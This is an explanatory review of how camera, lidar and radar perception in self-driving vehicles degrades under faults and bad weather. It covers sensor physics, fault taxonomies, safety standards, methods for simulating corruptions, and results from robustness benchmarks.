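# Robustness of autonomous-vehicle perception to abnormal sensor conditions, and what performance can be guaranteed

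## What does a self-driving vehicle's perception system do, and what is an abnormal sensor condition?

A self-driving vehicle, or autonomous vehicle, is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Its perception system consists of sensors and the software that turns their raw measurements into a description of the road, its users and the free space around them. The computer uses this description to plan the vehicle's movements. The main sensors are cameras, lidar (which measures with laser light) and radar (which measures with radio waves). Fog, low sun, dirt, a worn component or a programming error can corrupt the data from any of them, and a vehicle that plans from a wrong description can hit something. Researchers who study perception robustness measure how much the description deteriorates under these abnormal conditions. It is harder to determine whether any limit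 on the deterioration can be guaranteed.

*Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) divides the output of a perception system into a physical description (where each object is, how fast it moves, what shape it has), a semantic description (whether it is a lorry or a cyclist) and a prediction of what it will do next. Cameras, lidars and radars contribute unequally to these three outputs because of the physics of each sensor.

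### How each sensor measures

A camera is a passive sensor that records light from the scene. A lens focuses the light onto a grid of pixels under a mosaic of colour filters, and a dedicated processor reconstructs a full-colour image, suppresses noise and balances bright and dark areas. The image carries the colour and texture that software needs to read a traffic sign or tell a pedestrian from a post. Viktor and Kiss (2026) explain in *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* that a single camera gives no direct depth, so a neural network has to estimate it, or a second lens supplies it through the shift between two views. They give the brightness range of a conventional camera as around 60 decibels, or roughly a thousand to one. A low sun above a shaded street easily exceeds that range, so parts of the picture turn white or black, and later processing cannot recover the lost detail.

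A lidar supplies its own light. The common type fires short laser pulses in known directions and times the echoes. The distance is r = cΔt/2n, where c is the speed of light, Δt the delay and n the refractive index of the air (practically 1), so an echo after one microsecond means a surface 150 metres away. Many such measurements make a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points with a brightness value for each. The geometry is precise and works in the dark. Range is the difficulty. Li and Ibanez-Guzman give the received power approximately as

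P = E · (cηA / 2r²) · β · T

where E is the pulse energy, η the efficiency of the system, A the area of the receiver, β the reflectance of the target and T the share of light that survives the trip through the air. Because of the r², an object at 200 metres returns a hundredth of the light that it would return at 20 metres, and eye-safety rules stop manufacturers from simply raising E. Dark paint acts through β. Fog, rain, dust and snow act through T.

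An automotive radar transmits radio waves about 4 millimetres long. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) describes the usual design, which emits a series of chirps, each a tone of rising frequency. The delay of an echo gives the range. The change in the echo from one chirp to the next gives the radial velocity (speed towards or away from the sensor). Small differences in arrival time across a row of antennas give the angle. A threshold test keeps only the peaks that stand out from the surrounding noise.

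A radar unit small enough for a car has room for few antennas, so it measures angle coarsely. Srivastav and Mandal list a resolution of 1° for a recent "4D" radar (one that also measures elevation), compared with 0.1° horizontally for a 32-beam lidar. At 100 metres, those angles span about 1.7 metres and 17 centimetres, roughly the widths of a car and a post. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes other limits. Radar doesn't measure sideways speed, so a pedestrian crossing straight ahead hardly registers as moving. The threshold test discards weak echoes before any neural network receives them, and reflections off other surfaces (multipath) can create ghost objects.

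Comparisons usually rank radar first in bad weather. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates it "very good" in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, and rates cameras and lidar "poor". But fog and rain affect radar and lidar differently. Srivastav and Mandal modelled the signal loss over 200 metres. Fog droplets scatter laser light strongly. By the formula they use, about 7% of the light survives that distance when visibility is 300 metres, and less than a millionth when visibility is 50 metres. Fog leaves radar largely unaffected. In rain, their model gives radar a larger loss than lidar, though neither loss is serious, and the main problem is false points from the drops. The model covers only loss along the path, not the effect of a film of water on the sensor's cover. Wu and colleagues caution that radar is not immune to precipitation.

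### From raw measurement to driving decision

In the conventional, modular design, a detector (a neural network trained on labelled examples) processes the image or point cloud and outputs a box around each object, such as a cyclist 60 metres ahead, with a class label and a confidence score. A tracker links the cyclist's box to boxes from earlier frames and estimates course and speed, often with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should now be and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Other software extrapolates the cyclist's path, a planner selects a trajectory for the car, and a controller converts it into steering and braking. The tracker can usually bridge a gap of a frame or two in the detections, but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres during a two-second gap.

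At some point in this chain, the software combines data from the sensors, a step called fusion. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi carries 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. In late fusion, each kind of sensor has its own detector, and another program matches the detected objects, giving more weight to camera and lidar for class and shape and to radar for speed. In early fusion, one network detects objects using data from several sensors together. According to Srivastav and Mandal, a weakness of late fusion is that in bad weather the matching program may keep discounting the radar's estimate of shape even when that estimate has become more reliable than the lidar's.

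In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey end-to-end driving models as an alternative to the modular chain. They argue that the chain's interfaces are brittle because engineers may tune a detector to a score only weakly related to planning, and the planner may receive an abstraction that has lost information from the original sensor data. An end-to-end model instead learns to map sensor data to a trajectory or to the controls, and its training is organised around the final driving task. Early versions mapped camera images directly to steering angles. Many recent ones keep detection, tracking or occupancy maps (grids that mark which space is occupied) inside the network. Robustness researchers can still measure how these intermediate outputs degrade, but if a model has none, they can assess only its driving.

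### Who responds when sensing fails

How dangerous a degraded camera is depends partly on who has to react. The standard scale of automation, SAE J3016, runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At the lower levels, which include adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, the human driver stays responsible and has to compensate for a dirty lens. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, no one has to be ready to take over, so the automated system must respond to a failure itself, for example by slowing down or stopping safely. This response is called the fallback.

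Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, draws the line in the same place. In remarks that TechRadar's *Waymos VD säger att självkörande system med enbart kameror inte räcker* reported, he called cameras alone a reasonable choice for driver assistance but not for a driverless service. His example was a Waymo car with a branch stuck in its wiper, blocking the camera's view; with its combination of lidar, radar and cameras it returned to the depot unaided. (Waymo has a commercial stake in the argument, since its rival Tesla relies on cameras.)

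Almost all self-driving systems are designed for a limited set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). A Level 4 system is responsible for driving only within its ODD, which can include operating hours. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin ran from 6 a.m. to midnight when it began in June 2025, later closed at 10 p.m., and now closes at 11 p.m. DonanımHaber reports that Elon Musk named object detection in low light as a main obstacle to longer hours, with cats in the dark as a hard case. Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate way to handle a limit of perception, provided that something on board detects when the vehicle reaches the boundary. An onboard clock can detect closing time, but fog density is much harder to check.

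### Five origins of a sensor fault

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in outward-looking ("exteroceptive") sensors by root cause. The group, at Politecnico di Milano, released the taxonomy with a toolkit for imitating the faults. Earlier surveys mostly sorted problems by sensor or by their effect on the vehicle, so they listed a cracked lens and an ageing laser separately even though both are hardware defects.

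| Origin | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels leave fixed dark or bright dots | An ageing laser diode loses power and range | The receiver's amplifier loses gain |
| Environmental | Low sun saturates the image | Fog scatters the beam and thins the point cloud | Reflections off infrastructure produce ghost targets |
| Calibration | Wrong lens parameters warp the geometry | A shifted mount displaces the whole point cloud | A misaligned antenna adds a constant error in direction |
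| Software | The image processor fails to reconstruct colours and outputs a pixelated picture | Lost data packets remove a sector of the scene | Processing delays yield an outdated list of targets |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light | A faulty scanner in fog leaves shifting blind spots | Heat bends the housing and tilts the beam, so ghost targets vary with temperature |

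The software class covers only faults in the sensor's own firmware, processing and drivers, so it excludes a neural network that misses a cyclist in a clean image. Calibration faults need particular attention because each sensor still produces plausible data when lidar points and camera pixels no longer line up. The same physical cause can also produce faults in two classes. For example, heat can deform a radar's housing, which is a hardware fault, or make its calibration parameters drift, which is a calibration fault.

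The synergistic class has the least evidence behind it. Possenti and colleagues derived its entries from combinations of single faults in the other classes, not from recorded incidents. Condensation inside a cracked lens is plausible, but how often such pairs of faults occur on the road is still unknown.

### Broken parts and working parts that are not good enough

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure occurs when a fault ends an intended behaviour. When a lidar's laser diode ages, for example, its loss of optical power is a fault, and the missing echoes from a dark car far ahead are an error. If the lidar can then no longer detect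 cars at the range its specification requires, that is a failure. Not every fault leads to a failure. A single dead pixel is a fault, but it rarely changes a detector's output.

*From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (Viktor, 2026), a review of 65 studies, adds a distinction between sensor problems and perception failure. Sensor degradation is a partial or progressive loss of measurement quality, and sensor failure is the loss of a required function. Perception failure is an unacceptable output from the software, whatever the sensor's condition. The distinction matters for diagnosis because low confidence in a camera detection may come from heavy rain, a dirty lens, overexposure or a defective image processor, and cleaning the lens fixes only one of these causes.

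Many dangerous conditions involve no broken part. For example, a working camera facing a low sun produces an image with a white patch, as its design implies. This kind of limitation is called a functional insufficiency, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers it. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, name two such weaknesses in machine learning: lack of robustness, where software behaves inconsistently on similar inputs, and lack of generalisation, where it reacts unpredictably to new events. The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Unknown hazardous scenarios are difficult to address because engineers can't write tests for scenarios they haven't thought of.

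A recall from July 2026 illustrates the difference. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency scene. The article adds that Tesla has faced a federal investigation over its software's difficulties in reduced visibility. Engadget describes the Zoox incident as a software glitch. If the sensors met their specification but the software could not recognise smoke, the case would count as an insufficiency, and replacing parts would not fix it.

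Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental faults under ISO 21448, with synergistic faults falling under both. They call all five "faults". A less ambiguous term is "abnormal sensor condition", which means any fault, disturbance or environment that makes sensor data differ from the data for which engineers designed or trained the perception software. What counts as abnormal therefore depends on the software, so night is abnormal for a detector trained only on daylight images but not for one also trained on night images.

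### Robust, safe, guaranteed

Robustness is how well performance holds up on degraded input compared with clean input. For example, a company might claim that its detector keeps 90% of its clean-weather score in simulated fog. The score is usually mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision (the share of reported objects that are really there) over levels of recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) and over object classes. Because mAP is an average, it does not show whether the loss comes from, say, distant parked cars or children at the kerb.

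Safety is a property of the whole vehicle in its surroundings. Viktor argues that a sensing system that loses several points of average precision may remain operational if it registers its own uncertainty and the vehicle adapts its driving, whereas a small, undetected position error beside a road boundary may create severe risk. A blocked rear camera matters little on a straight motorway but becomes critical in a lane change. Robust perception is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A car with a fragile detector may be safe, though of limited use, if it pulls over safely as soon as fog appears, and a car with an excellent detector can still plan a reckless overtaking manoeuvre.

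A performance guarantee is a bound on perception error, stated with the conditions under which it holds and the level of confidence in it. In an invented example, a system is guaranteed with 95% confidence to miss at most one in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres when visibility is above 100 metres. A valid guarantee can still be worthless if the bound is too loose, such as one missed pedestrian in three. A high benchmark score is not a guarantee, because it measures performance only on the samples tested, and a guarantee must also cover untested cases.

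Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another. According to Viktor, a laboratory measurement of a sensor supports statements about attenuation or noise but cannot establish that perception is robust. A perception experiment supports conclusions about the task within the tested data but does not test the fallback. Trials with a complete vehicle provide stronger evidence, but only within the scenarios and ODD they cover. Possenti and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own toolkit. They have not calibrated its severity settings against measurements of degraded hardware, and they ask readers to treat the results as "sensitivity evidence" and not as safety figures.

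## How are sensor faults and bad weather turned into test inputs?

Most robustness tests begin with data that a vehicle recorded in good conditions. A program alters the recording to resemble one made in fog or with a broken sensor, and the perception software processes the altered version. Researchers call each controlled change a corruption and apply it at several severity levels. The boxes that annotators drew around cars and pedestrians in the clean recording stay valid, so nobody has to label the scene again.

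Recordings of real bad weather are scarce. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) presents a fog model for lidar and uses a dataset with 3,469 clear-weather scenes for training but only 786 dense-fog scenes for testing, which contain 28 cyclists in total. Measuring robustness also requires comparing the same traffic in clear air and in fog, which is impossible to record.

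### Noise, blur, glare and dirt in camera images

In the formulas below, J is the brightness of a pixel in the clean image and I is its brightness after the corruption.

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel to imitate disturbances in the sensor's electronics. The noisy image is I = J + n, where J is the clean image and n comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Poisson noise imitates the grain of a dark scene. Light arrives as individual photons, and a pixel that receives N photons on average gets a count that varies by about √N, so the relative error is 10% at 100 photons but 50% at 4. In code, I = Poisson(kJ)/k, where k is the number of photons per unit of brightness and a lower k imitates a darker scene. Impulse noise turns each pixel black or white with probability p to imitate dead pixels or transmission errors. Hsiang and Chen (2024), in *Development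 of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, also corrupt blocks of neighbouring pixels and whole columns.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, I = k ∗ J, where J is the original image, I is the blurred image and the kernel k contains the weights. A disc-shaped kernel imitates a lens out of focus, and a line-shaped one imitates motion. Using one line kernel for the whole image is a simplification because it blurs every part equally. When a car drives straight ahead, the kerb beside it moves quickly across the image, while the point on the horizon that the car is heading towards hardly moves.

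Glare and lens dirt are usually simulated by overlaying them on the original image J to produce the test image I. Glare adds light up to the sensor's limit, I = min(J + G, I_max), where G is a bright patch that fades with distance from the sun or headlamp. Dirt blocks light, giving I = (1 − m)J + mD, where D is the colour of the dirt and m is its opacity, from 0 (clean glass) to 1 (fully blocked).

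Raindrops on a windscreen are harder to imitate, because each drop bends light like a small lens. Hsiang and Chen describe an earlier method that produced nearly photorealistic results but took three minutes per image. At 30 frames per second, a minute of video would take 90 hours. Another group put wet glass 3 to 5 centimetres in front of a real camera. This gets the optics right, but it works only for static scenes, because each scene needs a second photograph without the water. The experimenters also could not precisely control the size or number of the drops.

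For fog, the program also needs to know how far away everything is. The standard formula is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where d is the distance to the object in that pixel and β is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light per metre. (In the lidar equation above, β stood for reflectance.) The share of the object's light that reaches the camera is t. The airlight A is the brightness of the fog itself, which scatters daylight into the lens. A nearby car therefore looks almost normal, and a distant one fades into a uniform grey. The distances come from lidar, a second camera or a neural network's estimate, and any error in them produces a patch of fog that is too thick or too thin. A grey overlay of constant opacity needs no distances, but it fades the car ahead as much as the horizon. The formula also assumes a single value of A for the whole image, which is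 reasonable by day but wrong at night, when headlamps and street lights illuminate the fog unevenly.

### The same fog in a camera and a lidar

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of light that survives the trip, T in the lidar equation, becomes exp(−2βr). Take β = 0.06 per metre, which Hahner and colleagues equate with a visibility of about 50 metres. (Visibility here is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, or ln 20 / β.) For a car 40 metres away:

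- camera contrast: exp(−0.06 × 40) = exp(−2.4) ≈ 9% of the clear-air value
- lidar echo: exp(−2 × 0.06 × 40) = exp(−4.8) ≈ 0.8% of the clear-air power

Echoes also weaken with the square of distance, so this echo is as faint as one from the same car at about 440 metres in clear air. At 10 metres the effect is much milder, and the figures are 55% and 30%.

The droplets also reflect light back to the sensor. Hahner and colleagues model both effects for each point of a clear-weather recording:

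1. The program reduces the brightness of the point by the factor exp(−2βr).
2. It calculates the echo from the fog between the sensor and the object, in steps of 10 centimetres, and finds the peak.
3. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place but becomes dimmer. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point to the distance of the fog peak, with some random scatter so that the false points don't form a perfect circle around the car.

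These steps reproduce a pattern in real recordings. In one foggy scene, with a hill on the left of the road and open space on the right, false points appeared only on the right, because the hill was close enough for its echoes to be stronger than the fog's. But the algorithm can only edit existing points, so it adds none for a beam that went into open sky and returned nothing in clear weather, although real fog would often have produced an echo.

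Hahner and colleagues call their fog simulation physically accurate, which is true of its core, but they had to fit other parts. They gave every object the same reflectivity constant, chosen so that the brightness values resembled those of real foggy scans, and they rescaled the results because the manufacturer doesn't disclose how the sensor adjusts its gain. They also assumed that fog is equally dense everywhere.

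Full physical models of weather can be too slow to run on a moving vehicle. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) wanted to corrupt live sensor data on a Volkswagen Passat. The complete weather models could not keep up in preliminary experiments, so the researchers instead kept each lidar point with probability exp(−αd), where d is its distance and α is just a severity setting, and scattered false points close to the car. This method processes more than five scans per second.

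Randomly deleting lidar points to simulate fog thins a dark car and a reflective road sign at the same distance equally, so both keep a sparse outline. In real fog, the car may vanish altogether because its weaker echoes all fall below the detection threshold, while the sign stays visible.

### Snow, lost beams and stray pulses

A single snowflake is large enough to block part of a laser beam. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) treat each flake as an opaque sphere. Their simulation scatters flakes at random around the sensor, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate, and calculates which ones each beam hits. A flake at distance r with reflectivity ρ that covers a fraction s of the beam returns an echo proportional to ρs/r². The strongest echo becomes the measured point.

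Echo strength falls with the square of distance, so a nearby flake can return a stronger echo than a much larger object farther away. Suppose a flake 5 metres away reflects 90% of the light that hits it and covers a tenth of the beam, and a car at 50 metres reflects half of the light that gets past. The flake's echo is then 20 times stronger, and the car's point is lost. If no flake's echo is stronger than the car's, the car's point only becomes dimmer, in proportion to the share of the beam that is blocked. An older simulator, LISA, dims all points according to distance, including those whose beams would have met no snow.

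Other lidar corruptions need little physics:

- For lost beams, the program deletes whole scan lines, so a 32-beam scan might keep 16, 8 or 4.
- For a reduced field of view, it deletes every point whose horizontal angle, atan2(y, x), lies outside a chosen range.
- Crosstalk occurs when a pulse from another vehicle's lidar arrives and the receiver takes it for its own echo. The calculated distance then has nothing to do with the scene, so the program gives a small share of the points random distances.
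- For an ageing laser, it multiplies all echoes by a factor f and deletes those that fall below the detection threshold. The maximum range shrinks by √f, so a laser at half power keeps 71% of its range.

### Radar corruptions

When another radar transmits in the same band, its signal raises the background noise, and weak targets fall below the detection threshold. A simple model adds random noise power to some directions of the scan.

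Geometry determines where a radar ghost target appears. If a car is 30 metres straight ahead and a guardrail runs parallel to the road 5 metres to the side, part of the echo returns by reflecting off the rail. The signal travels 30 metres out and 31.6 metres back, so the radar calculates a range of 30.8 metres, half the round trip. This echo arrives from about 18° to the side, so the ghost car appears roughly 10 metres to the side, behind the rail.

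Water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal on the way out and again on the way back. Since the echo of a small target falls with the fourth power of distance, a film that weakens the signal by L decibels each way multiplies the detection range by 10^(−2L/40). A loss of 3 decibels each way shortens a 200-metre range to about 142 metres.

Possenti and colleagues include such effects among the 26 radar routines in their toolkit. A few of the routines use established formulas. Rain weakens the signal by kR^a decibels per kilometre, where R is the rain rate and k and a depend on frequency and polarisation. If a fraction f of the antenna elements fails, the loss is −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, or 6 decibels when half fail. The routines work on processed scans from a rotating radar. These scans contain direction, range and echo power but no speed, so the routines cannot simulate errors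 in radial velocity, the quantity that automotive radar measures best.

### Sensors that disagree

A calibration error shifts the data of one sensor relative to the others. To simulate this, the program replaces each lidar point p with Rp + s, where R is a small rotation and s a small displacement, and leaves the camera image unchanged. A rotation of 1° moves a point at 40 metres by 70 centimetres, which is enough to line up a pedestrian's lidar points with the wall beside them in the camera image. A rotation of 3° moves the same point by 2.1 metres.

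To simulate a timing error, the program replaces one sensor's current frame with an earlier one. Possenti and colleagues use delays of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames. In the dataset they use to demonstrate the toolkit, the camera and lidar record 10 frames per second and the radar records 4, so an 8-frame delay is 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar and 2 seconds for the radar. An object approaching at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds and 28 metres in 2 seconds, although both delays have the same nominal severity.

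Simulated weather must affect all sensors together. If a program adds fog only to the camera image, a fusion network can rely on a lidar scan that is clearer than real fog would allow. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for detectors that combine camera and lidar, therefore converts the settings of Hahner's lidar fog simulation into matching settings for the images.

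### Toolkits and ready-made datasets

Some groups publish their corruption program and others the corrupted recordings. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues contains 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It covers more than the weather models do, including hardware, calibration and software faults, but in less depth, because it reproduces symptoms rather than the underlying wave physics. For example, its lidar fog routine weakens echoes by the usual exponential factor and then deletes everything beyond the visibility distance.

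The toolkit's main advance is that it simulates faults over time, in bursts of consecutive frames. A crack or a patch of dirt keeps its shape throughout a burst, transient noise changes from frame to frame, and an ageing laser can worsen gradually from "mild" to "extreme". The toolkit records the type, severity and random seed of each fault, so another laboratory can recreate any frame.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), by contrast, is a finished set of videos. It applies 12 camera corruptions at five levels to ten clips of about 4.3 seconds, selected from drives in Michigan, which gives 600 corrupted clips. Users get identical test material without running any code, and each corrupted frame lines up with its clean original. But they cannot add lidar or radar data, or extend a clip to see how a tracker behaves after ten seconds of glare.

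Hsiang and Chen generate the whole scene in a driving simulator. This gives them exact distances and lets them choose the traffic freely, but the images are artificial. They chose specialised software partly because the weather controls in the game engines that earlier studies used had no real-world units.

### How researchers choose severity levels

The settings in *MultiCorrupt* show how mixed the scales are:

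| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snow, approximate intensity | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Lidar beams left of 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Lidar points removed at random | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Rotation between lidar and cameras | 1° in 20% of the data | 2° in 40% | 3° in 60% |
| Chance that a camera frame is missing | 20% | 40% | 60% |
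| Added image brightness, no physical unit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Severity levels can't be compared across conditions, so level 2 fog isn't necessarily as severe as level 2 overexposure. The misalignment levels change the angle and the share of affected data at the same time, so a drop in score can't be traced to either one.

Even values given in physical units may not be comparable across papers. Hahner and colleagues give 0 to 2.5 mm/h as the typical range of snowfall. *MultiCorrupt* uses their method with rates from 2 to 28 times that upper limit. Part of this gap may come from different ways of measuring snowfall, since an hour's snowfall is much deeper as settled snow than as meltwater. Definitions of "visibility" also vary. Possenti and colleagues define it by a contrast of 2%, not 5%, so the fog that Hahner and colleagues label 50 metres has a visibility of 65 metres under the 2% definition.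 Fog with a visibility of 50 metres under the 2% definition is denser, with β = 0.078, and a lidar echo from 40 metres is then about four times weaker than in the worked example.

Equal steps on a test scale do not raise the difficulty by equal amounts. Hsiang and Chen divide fog into five bands, each covering 36 metres of visibility, from 200 down to 20 metres. Because β is inversely proportional to visibility, it rises almost 30 times as much across the last band as across the first. Their rain levels start at 43 mm/h, already a downpour, so the tests include no lighter rain and might miss a detector that fails in ordinary rain.

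Many severity scales are not tied to physical quantities. Aher sets the five levels of *DRIVE-C* at 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a normalised scale, from barely perceptible to severe. Each clip also has a "sensor health" index, which falls steadily as severity rises. This is to be expected because Aher calculates the index from the severity setting, though he presents the fall as confirmation that the index is well ordered. Most of the toolkit's presets are also rules of thumb.

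None of these collections relates its severity levels to how often the conditions occur. Expected performance on the road would be the sum of p(c, s) × M(c, s) over all corruptions c and severities s, where M is the detector's score and p is the share of driving time spent in that condition. Beemelmanns and colleagues average the scores with equal weight for every corruption type and severity level, so a 70 mm/h snowstorm counts as much as light fog. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but it doesn't estimate performance on any real road. For some corruptions, p is practically zero. For example, the 41 camera perturbations that Lambertenghi and colleagues apply include zigzag patterns and images reduced to outlines, which test a network's sensitivity but don't imitate any driving condition.

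### What the models leave out

Most weather models change the air and leave the road dry, but Hahner and colleagues also simulate wet roads. A film of water makes asphalt more mirror-like, so it reflects laser light away from the sensor. Their analysis of real recordings identified wet roads as the main cause of missing road points. Their program calculates the reflection from the water film, combines it with the reflection from dry asphalt according to water depth, and deletes points whose signal falls below the sensor's noise level. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) say in *LiDAR snow sim* that they tested the released snow and wet-ground code on only one dataset.

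Spray is a larger gap. A lorry on a wet motorway throws up a dense, moving cloud behind its wheels, often where a following car needs to measure distance. Uniform fog and evenly scattered snowflakes don't have this structure. Traffic also doesn't react to simulated weather. In a clear-weather recording with added fog, the other drivers keep their dry-road speeds and leave their fog lamps off.

How long a fault lasts matters because trackers can bridge short gaps. *MultiCorrupt* removes camera frames independently at each moment. Even at the strongest level, with a 60% chance of loss, a camera misses ten frames in a row only 0.6% of the time, whereas a camera with a broken cable misses every frame. Possenti and colleagues address this by scheduling faults in bursts, but their toolkit allows at most one fault per frame, except in nine routines with built-in combinations.

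Real conditions overlap, as when rain falls on a dirty lens at night. Nine corruptions form 36 pairs, even with only one severity each. Hsiang and Chen reduced the number of combinations by discarding corruptions with similar effects and then testing pairs of the remaining three: fog, raindrops and blocks of faulty pixels. A city detector trained on clean images averaged 68.3 points of precision on the single corruptions and 40.8 on the pairs. This comparison probably overstates the effect of combining corruptions, because every pair that included fog used visibilities of 42.5 or 27.5 metres, while the single-corruption set appears to have included much thinner fog.

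## How far does perception performance fall in corruption benchmarks?

A corruption benchmark consists of a labelled dataset, a fixed list of corruptions and severity levels, and a formula that combines the results into a score. The format comes from image classification, where Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to ordinary photographs, at five severity levels each. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection, including street scenes. It also specified that detectors should not be trained on these corruptions, because the score should measure performance in conditions absent from their training data.

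Driving researchers then designed their own corruptions. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) presented an early benchmark for lidar. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defined 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar and applied them at five severity levels to three public datasets, creating KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Robo3D covers models that use only lidar, and Beemelmanns and colleagues added *MultiCorrupt* for fusion detectors. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboBEV for models that turn several camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map seen from above. RoboBEV has 866,736 images, covering eight camera corruptions at three severity levels. Its test set is also called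 nuScenes-C, but its scores are not comparable with those from the 2023 nuScenes-C.

### Three scores and two rankings

The simplest score is the average under corruption. If S(c, s) is a detector's score under corruption c at severity s, then

S_cor = average of S(c, s) over all corruptions and severity levels

A second score is the share of clean performance retained, S_cor / S_clean. Dong and colleagues report the complement, the percentage lost. The third, corruption error, compares the detector's shortfall from a perfect score with that of a chosen baseline detector:

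CE(c) = Σ (1 − S(c, s)) / Σ (1 − S_baseline(c, s)), summed over the severity levels s

A value below 100% means that the detector does better than the baseline under that corruption. Researchers then average CE over the corruptions.

These scores can disagree. In an invented example with one corruption, the baseline scores 30 out of 100 on corrupted data:

| | Clean score | Corrupted score | Share retained | Corruption error |
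|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60 | 39 | 65% | 61/70 = 87% |
| Detector B | 45 | 36 | 80% | 64/70 = 91% |

Detector A finds more objects in both conditions, and yet B wins on the share retained because it had less to lose.

The same thing happens with real detectors. RoboBEV uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. On clean images, Sparse4D scores 0.544 and the older DETR3D scores 0.422. Under corruption, Sparse4D retains 55% of its clean score and DETR3D retains 71%, which works out to an average of about 0.299 for both. Sparse4D is therefore much better in good conditions and no worse in bad ones, despite retaining a smaller share. Similarly, in Dong and colleagues' results, PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, retains slightly more of its mAP than CenterPoint (84.6% against 84.0%) but has less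 than half of CenterPoint's mAP under corruption (23.4 against 49.8).

### Which corruptions cause the largest losses?

In the nuScenes-C tests by Dong and colleagues, the lidar-only detector CenterPoint and the camera-only detector BEVFormer fail differently. The figures are mAP averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 |
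| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 |
| Gaussian noise in the sensor's data | 45.8 | 15.0 |
| Fast-moving objects | 44.3 | 20.2 |
| Motion blur | – | 19.8 |
| Lidar field of view reduced | 20.8 | – |
| Error in correcting for the car's own motion | 11.0 | – |

All four camera-only detectors in this test lost more than 40% of their clean score on average, while the lidar-only detectors lost less than 20%. The two averages cover different sets of corruptions, since some, such as blur, don't apply to lidar, so they are only roughly comparable. Simulated strong sunlight did not lower BEVFormer's score, probably because the simulation was mild. Real low sun can erase part of the image.

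The largest loss for lidar came from errors in the software correction for the car's own motion, which weather tests alone would miss. The lidar in nuScenes completes 20 scans per second, and a car at 50 km/h moves 70 centimetres during each one. Software therefore shifts the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. When Dong and colleagues added small random errors to the vehicle position and orientation used in this correction, CenterPoint lost four-fifths of its mAP.

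Results for the same nominal condition also vary between datasets. Simulated snow cut the score of the lidar detector PV-RCNN by 38% on KITTI-C (from 84.4 to 52.4), but cut CenterPoint's by only 6% on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors are more robust because their training data include bad weather such as rain. The scoring rules may also contribute. On KITTI, a car counts as found only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least 70% (the shared volume divided by the combined volume), while nuScenes uses only the distance between their centres on the ground. A predicted box in the right place but with the wrong size or angle can therefore fail KITTI's test and pass the nuScenes one.

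Snow and darkness are also among the most damaging conditions for cameras in RoboBEV. BEVFormer kept about 80% of its NDS in fog and in overexposed images, 49% in the dark and 36% in snow. One version of another detector, BEVDet, kept only 12% in the dark. The size of the pixel change does not predict the loss. Motion blur cost BEVFormer almost half its score although it hardly alters the overall distribution of brightness values, while overexposure shifts the whole distribution and cost it only about a fifth.

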